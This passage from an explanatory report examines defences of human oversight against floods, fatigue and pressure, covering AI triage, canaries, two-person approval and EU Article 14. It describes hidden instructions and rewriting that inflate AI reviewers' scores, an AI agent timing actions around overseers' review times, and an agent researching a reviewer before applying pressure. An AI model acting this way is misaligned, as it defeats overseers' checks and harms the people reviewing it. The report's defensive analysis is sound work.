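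Reviewers have less to judge when many actions can't do lasting harm, which is why Anthropic's sandbox reduced permission requests so much. Dykstra suggests a similar rule for an AI agent that defends a network. The agent may isolate a suspicious computer temporarily, but an operator must confirm any lasting change. Dykstra adds that people must decide in advance which actions the agent can take alone, and that the agent should have less authority when its evidence is weak.

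Attackers can still exploit temporary actions. Someone who can make ordinary traffic look suspicious could get the agent to cut off a legitimate service repeatedly. The operator also has to decide whether to extend each isolation, so a flood of false signals could still fill the operator's queue. Some brief actions also do permanent harm. For example, nobody can take back private data once an agent has sent it to a stranger.

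### AI triage and AI review

An AI reviewer can read thousands of submissions a day without tiring, and there is now good evidence that it can also review them well. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 124 draft papers. The human reviewers were well-paid experts, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews. GPT-5.5 compared the two sets without knowing which was which, and former journal editors also judged a sample. The AI reviews did better on every criterion and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

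In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, an earlier study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those by each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, unlike in King and Worthington's study, which used a newer model. The AI reviewers also raised many points that no human reviewer had made.

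Both studies show that AI is good at finding problems in papers whose authors were not trying to fool it, so neither tests security. King and Worthington's reviewers were also advising authors on how to improve a draft, not deciding what to let through.

#### Fooling the filter

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested a way to influence AI reviewers. They gave a language model a paper and its AI review, and asked it to rewrite the paper. The scientific content did not improve, but AI reviewers raised their scores by an average of 0.45 points. This is a modest gain on a scale where human reviewers averaged 4.3, but the method takes only one prompt and breaks no conference rule, since authors may use AI to polish their writing. An attacker with access to the same model as the reviewer can also test one version after another before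 submitting anything, which would be impossible with a human expert.

Hidden instructions also still work on some systems. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers and found current models susceptible to them. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 50 rejected papers with added text meant to influence them. Its own system's scores changed least on average, but the change varied widely between papers, with a standard deviation of about two points. An attacker who can submit many papers needs the text to work on only a few. AI referees may also give in to pressure. *When AI reviews science* (2026) describes an experiment that answers an AI referee's criticisms with a confident rebuttal containing no evidence. Anyone who relies on AI triage could run the same check.

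#### Shared errors

A second AI reviewer adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share m of harmful items, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The chance that both miss a given item is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful items and their errors are independent, 4% of harmful items get past both. That share rises to 12% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of 1, it is 20%, because the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

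AI reviewers resemble one another. Kim and colleagues found that 21% of criticisms overlapped between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3% between pairs of humans. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between different AI reviewers' scores and 0.15 between AI and human scores. These figures measure agreement about honest papers. AI reviewers' misses could be more correlated during an attack, because an attacker can look for an input that fools one model and hope it fools the others. Dykstra warns that two models with the same prompts, tools and data are not an independent check, and recommends tests or analysis software that the AI under review did not write and can't change.

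#### What to leave to the filter

*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) separates integrity checks, such as whether a paper's citations exist, from judgements of scientific quality. AI triage is safest for integrity checks. A program could have rejected the curl report about a nonexistent function in seconds. Attackers can respond by getting the checkable facts right, but that takes more effort than inventing them.

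A filter can reorder the review queue without removing anything from it. If it approves some items on its own, people can review a random sample of them. A 5% sample has only a 5% chance of catching a single malicious item but a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20, so sampling works much better against a long campaign than against one well-prepared attack.

### Rotation, friction and review time

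Mitchell and colleagues propose, but do not test, several ways to keep overseers of AI agents alert. Employers would enforce breaks, split long tasks into shifts, and rotate people between tasks or between working with and without AI. Regular practice without AI would also preserve the skills that reviewers need to judge its work. Mackworth's watchers recovered after a break, but the English mammogram readers showed no decline in the first place. An attacker who knows the schedule could strike during a handover, so changing shifts at irregular times would be safer.

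Mitchell and colleagues also want to add deliberate friction, which makes a person think before approving. A reviewer might have to record a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, or state the assumption behind an approval. Recording a decision first should help against an attacker who controls the AI's advice, because the reviewer already has an opinion to compare the advice with. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike such systems.

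Friction also uses up oversight capacity. If writing down a reason doubles the time a reviewer spends on each request, an attacker needs only about half as many decoys to overwhelm the reviewer, as Huang and Zhu's product principle implies. Friction therefore makes most sense for a few high-stakes actions. But an attacker may then split a high-stakes action into small steps that don't trigger the friction. Mitchell and colleagues suggest showing reviewers related actions together to help them judge, which might also reveal the split.

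#### Measuring attention

Employers could detect rubber-stamping by tracking how long reviews take. Reviewers may have stopped reading if review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or if review times do not rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent and whether they ask for more information when the stakes are higher.

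Measuring review time can fail to reveal inattention, however. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Dietlind Cymek and colleagues asked people to find defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had already checked the boards. The robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Neither group rushed, and both looked over almost the whole of each board. The people who relied on the robot apparently looked without paying full attention, which their review times would not have shown.

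Staff who know about the timer can also leave a request open for a minute before approving it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any such measure loses value once people aim for it, and that employers could use the data for surveillance or performance reviews. Attackers could use the data too. An AI agent could use its overseer's review times to predict what the overseer won't inspect and time its actions accordingly, so it should not have access to them.

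### Planted test items

Planting known errors among real items directly measures whether a reviewer is paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, switch tasks or get more training. Airports have long done something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Planted items can also reduce the low-prevalence effect by making targets less rare. In a queue of 1,000 items with ten real threats, adding 100 test items raises the share of targets from 1% to 10%. For the imaginary observer in the earlier table, the best criterion would then shift, cutting misses from 70% to 34%. The observer would also have 10% more items to check and would raise more false alarms. For real people, the benefit also depends on how closely the test items match the real targets, as Becker and colleagues found.

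An attacker can exploit the limits of testing reviewers by choosing something that looks unlike any test item, so employers need to keep changing the test items and keep them secret. Estimating a reviewer's miss rate precisely also takes many items. If a reviewer misses ten of 50, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 31%.

According to Baumann and colleagues, the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning set a related trap for its reviewers by marking the PDFs of papers to detect anyone who gave them to an AI model. It flagged about 1% of all reviews, submitted by reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers as a result. This shows that planted traps can work at scale, although the marks detected rule-breaking, not missed errors. Reviewers who learn about the marks may look for ways to remove them.

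### Two-person approval

If two people must approve an action, an attacker has to deceive or coerce both. But the second review takes time that could be spent on other items. In the earlier example, an analyst could read 96 alerts a day. Suppose an organisation has two such analysts, and each misses 20% of the real threats among the alerts they read. They can divide the alerts between them, or both read the same ones and act if either is suspicious. The table shows the share of real threats they would catch under each arrangement.

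| | Ordinary day (109 alerts) | Day with 300 decoys (409 alerts) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts divide the alerts | 80% | 38% |
| Both read the same alerts, with independent errors | 85% | 23% |
| Both read the same alerts, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors | 78% | 21% |

If analysts' errors are independent, having two of them review each case works slightly better than single review on an ordinary day, but much worse during a flood of cases. If their errors are partly shared, it works worse in both situations. Organisations should therefore save double review for rare, high-stakes decisions and protect time for it.

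Reviewers often make the same errors because they rely on each other and on the same tools. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared pairs and individuals on simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the aid failed to report, and to follow the aid when other instruments showed it was wrong. A second reviewer who sees that a trusted colleague has approved something has a further reason not to look closely. Hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has decided should reduce this effect, but it won't help if both receive the same misleading information.

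Attackers have also got around the two-person rule by controlling both roles, as some of the 2012 bank thieves did with stolen passwords. Jia Tan became one of the two maintainers of xz Utils, so a rule requiring both to approve a release would have left Lasse Collin as the only real check.

### Protecting overseers from pressure

A reviewer who fears retaliation may let through something they know is harmful. In the earlier calculation, a 1% chance of a threat after each removal raised a moderator's threshold for removing a post from 20% to 40%. If hiding the moderator's name cut the chance of a threat to 0.1%, the threshold would fall to 22%.

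Organisations can keep reviewers anonymous by issuing decisions in a team's name, with a private record of who made them so that reviewers stay accountable to their employer. No controlled trial shows how much anonymity reduces harassment, but it should at least hinder AI agents that research a reviewer before applying pressure, as one did before attacking Scott Shambaugh. People who want to appeal lose the chance to confront the reviewer and need another way to contest the decision. A determined attacker may still identify reviewers through leaks, through their writing, or by bribing an insider.

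A volunteer who faces a lawsuit alone may give in to a baseless claim because fighting it would cost too much. If the organisation promises in advance to pay for a lawyer and handle the police report, the volunteer has much less reason to give in. Ditz and colleagues recommend training people to respond to coercion, with a set procedure for reporting threats and a secure channel for whistleblowers. These measures are plausible but largely untested. A promise of help does little against a physical threat, and attackers could flood the reporting channel.

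Pressure can also come from inside the organisation. Managers have more authority than overseers on Ditz and colleagues' map, so an attacker who takes over or imitates a manager's account can order a reviewer to approve something. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee an output whose approval benefits them, and that employers drop targets that reward quick approval. Contractors can put pressure on reviewers too, as Facebook's did in Phoenix, so hiring one does not by itself make reviewers independent. Independent reviewers may also know less about the system and its normal behaviour.

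### What Article 14 requires

The EU has made human oversight of high-risk AI systems a legal duty, but the duty does not yet apply. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, notice faults, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and stop the system safely.

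A further rule covers AI systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the check disproportionate. A waiver removes the second reviewer from some of the decisions with the most serious consequences for the people identified.

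These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as many medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared, and it dealt with quality management.

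Article 14 does not limit how many items a person may have to oversee or say what should happen when nobody is available to review one. But it requires measures in proportion to the risk and covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a regulator could argue that a system without protection against flooding does not comply. Much will depend on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A company could pass a checklist by providing a stop button and a training course, but only an experiment that includes a flood or a deceptive adviser would show whether overseers can still use the button when someone is trying to prevent it.

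### The defences compared

| Defence | Attack it counters | Evidence that it works | New weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed design | Approval by default during a flood | The rule itself blocks unread items; a maintainer's refusal stopped malicious code in July 2026 | A flood can halt the work |
| Reserved capacity and sender limits | Floods from new accounts or a few senders | Mostly calculation | Newcomers wait; attackers create many accounts or become trusted |
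| Sandboxes and reversible actions | Approval fatigue | 84% fewer requests in Anthropic's own use | Attackers can trigger false containment; data leaks are permanent |
| AI triage and review | Floods of machine-written items | AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts, with no attacker present | Attackers can rehearse against the model; errors may be shared |
| Rotation and breaks | Exhaustion | Breaks restored attention in Mackworth's laboratory | Predictable handovers |
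| Deliberate friction | Rubber-stamping | More informative requests helped volunteers, but forced reflection is less tested for AI agents | Slower reviews make flooding easier |
| Tracking review time | Unnoticed inattention | Weak; people can look for long enough and still miss defects | Surveillance, and staff who wait before clicking |
| Planted test items | Inattention and the low-prevalence effect | Laboratory gains when tests resemble real targets | Attackers choose something unlike the tests |
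| Two-person approval | Deception or coercion of one person | Mixed; pairs did no better than individuals in a flight simulation | Less capacity during a flood; one attacker may control both roles |
| Hidden identities and legal support | Harassment and threats | No controlled trials | Harder appeals; leaks by insiders |
| Independent staffing | Pressure from managers, and conflicts of interest | Reasoning and individual cases | Reviewers may know less about the system |
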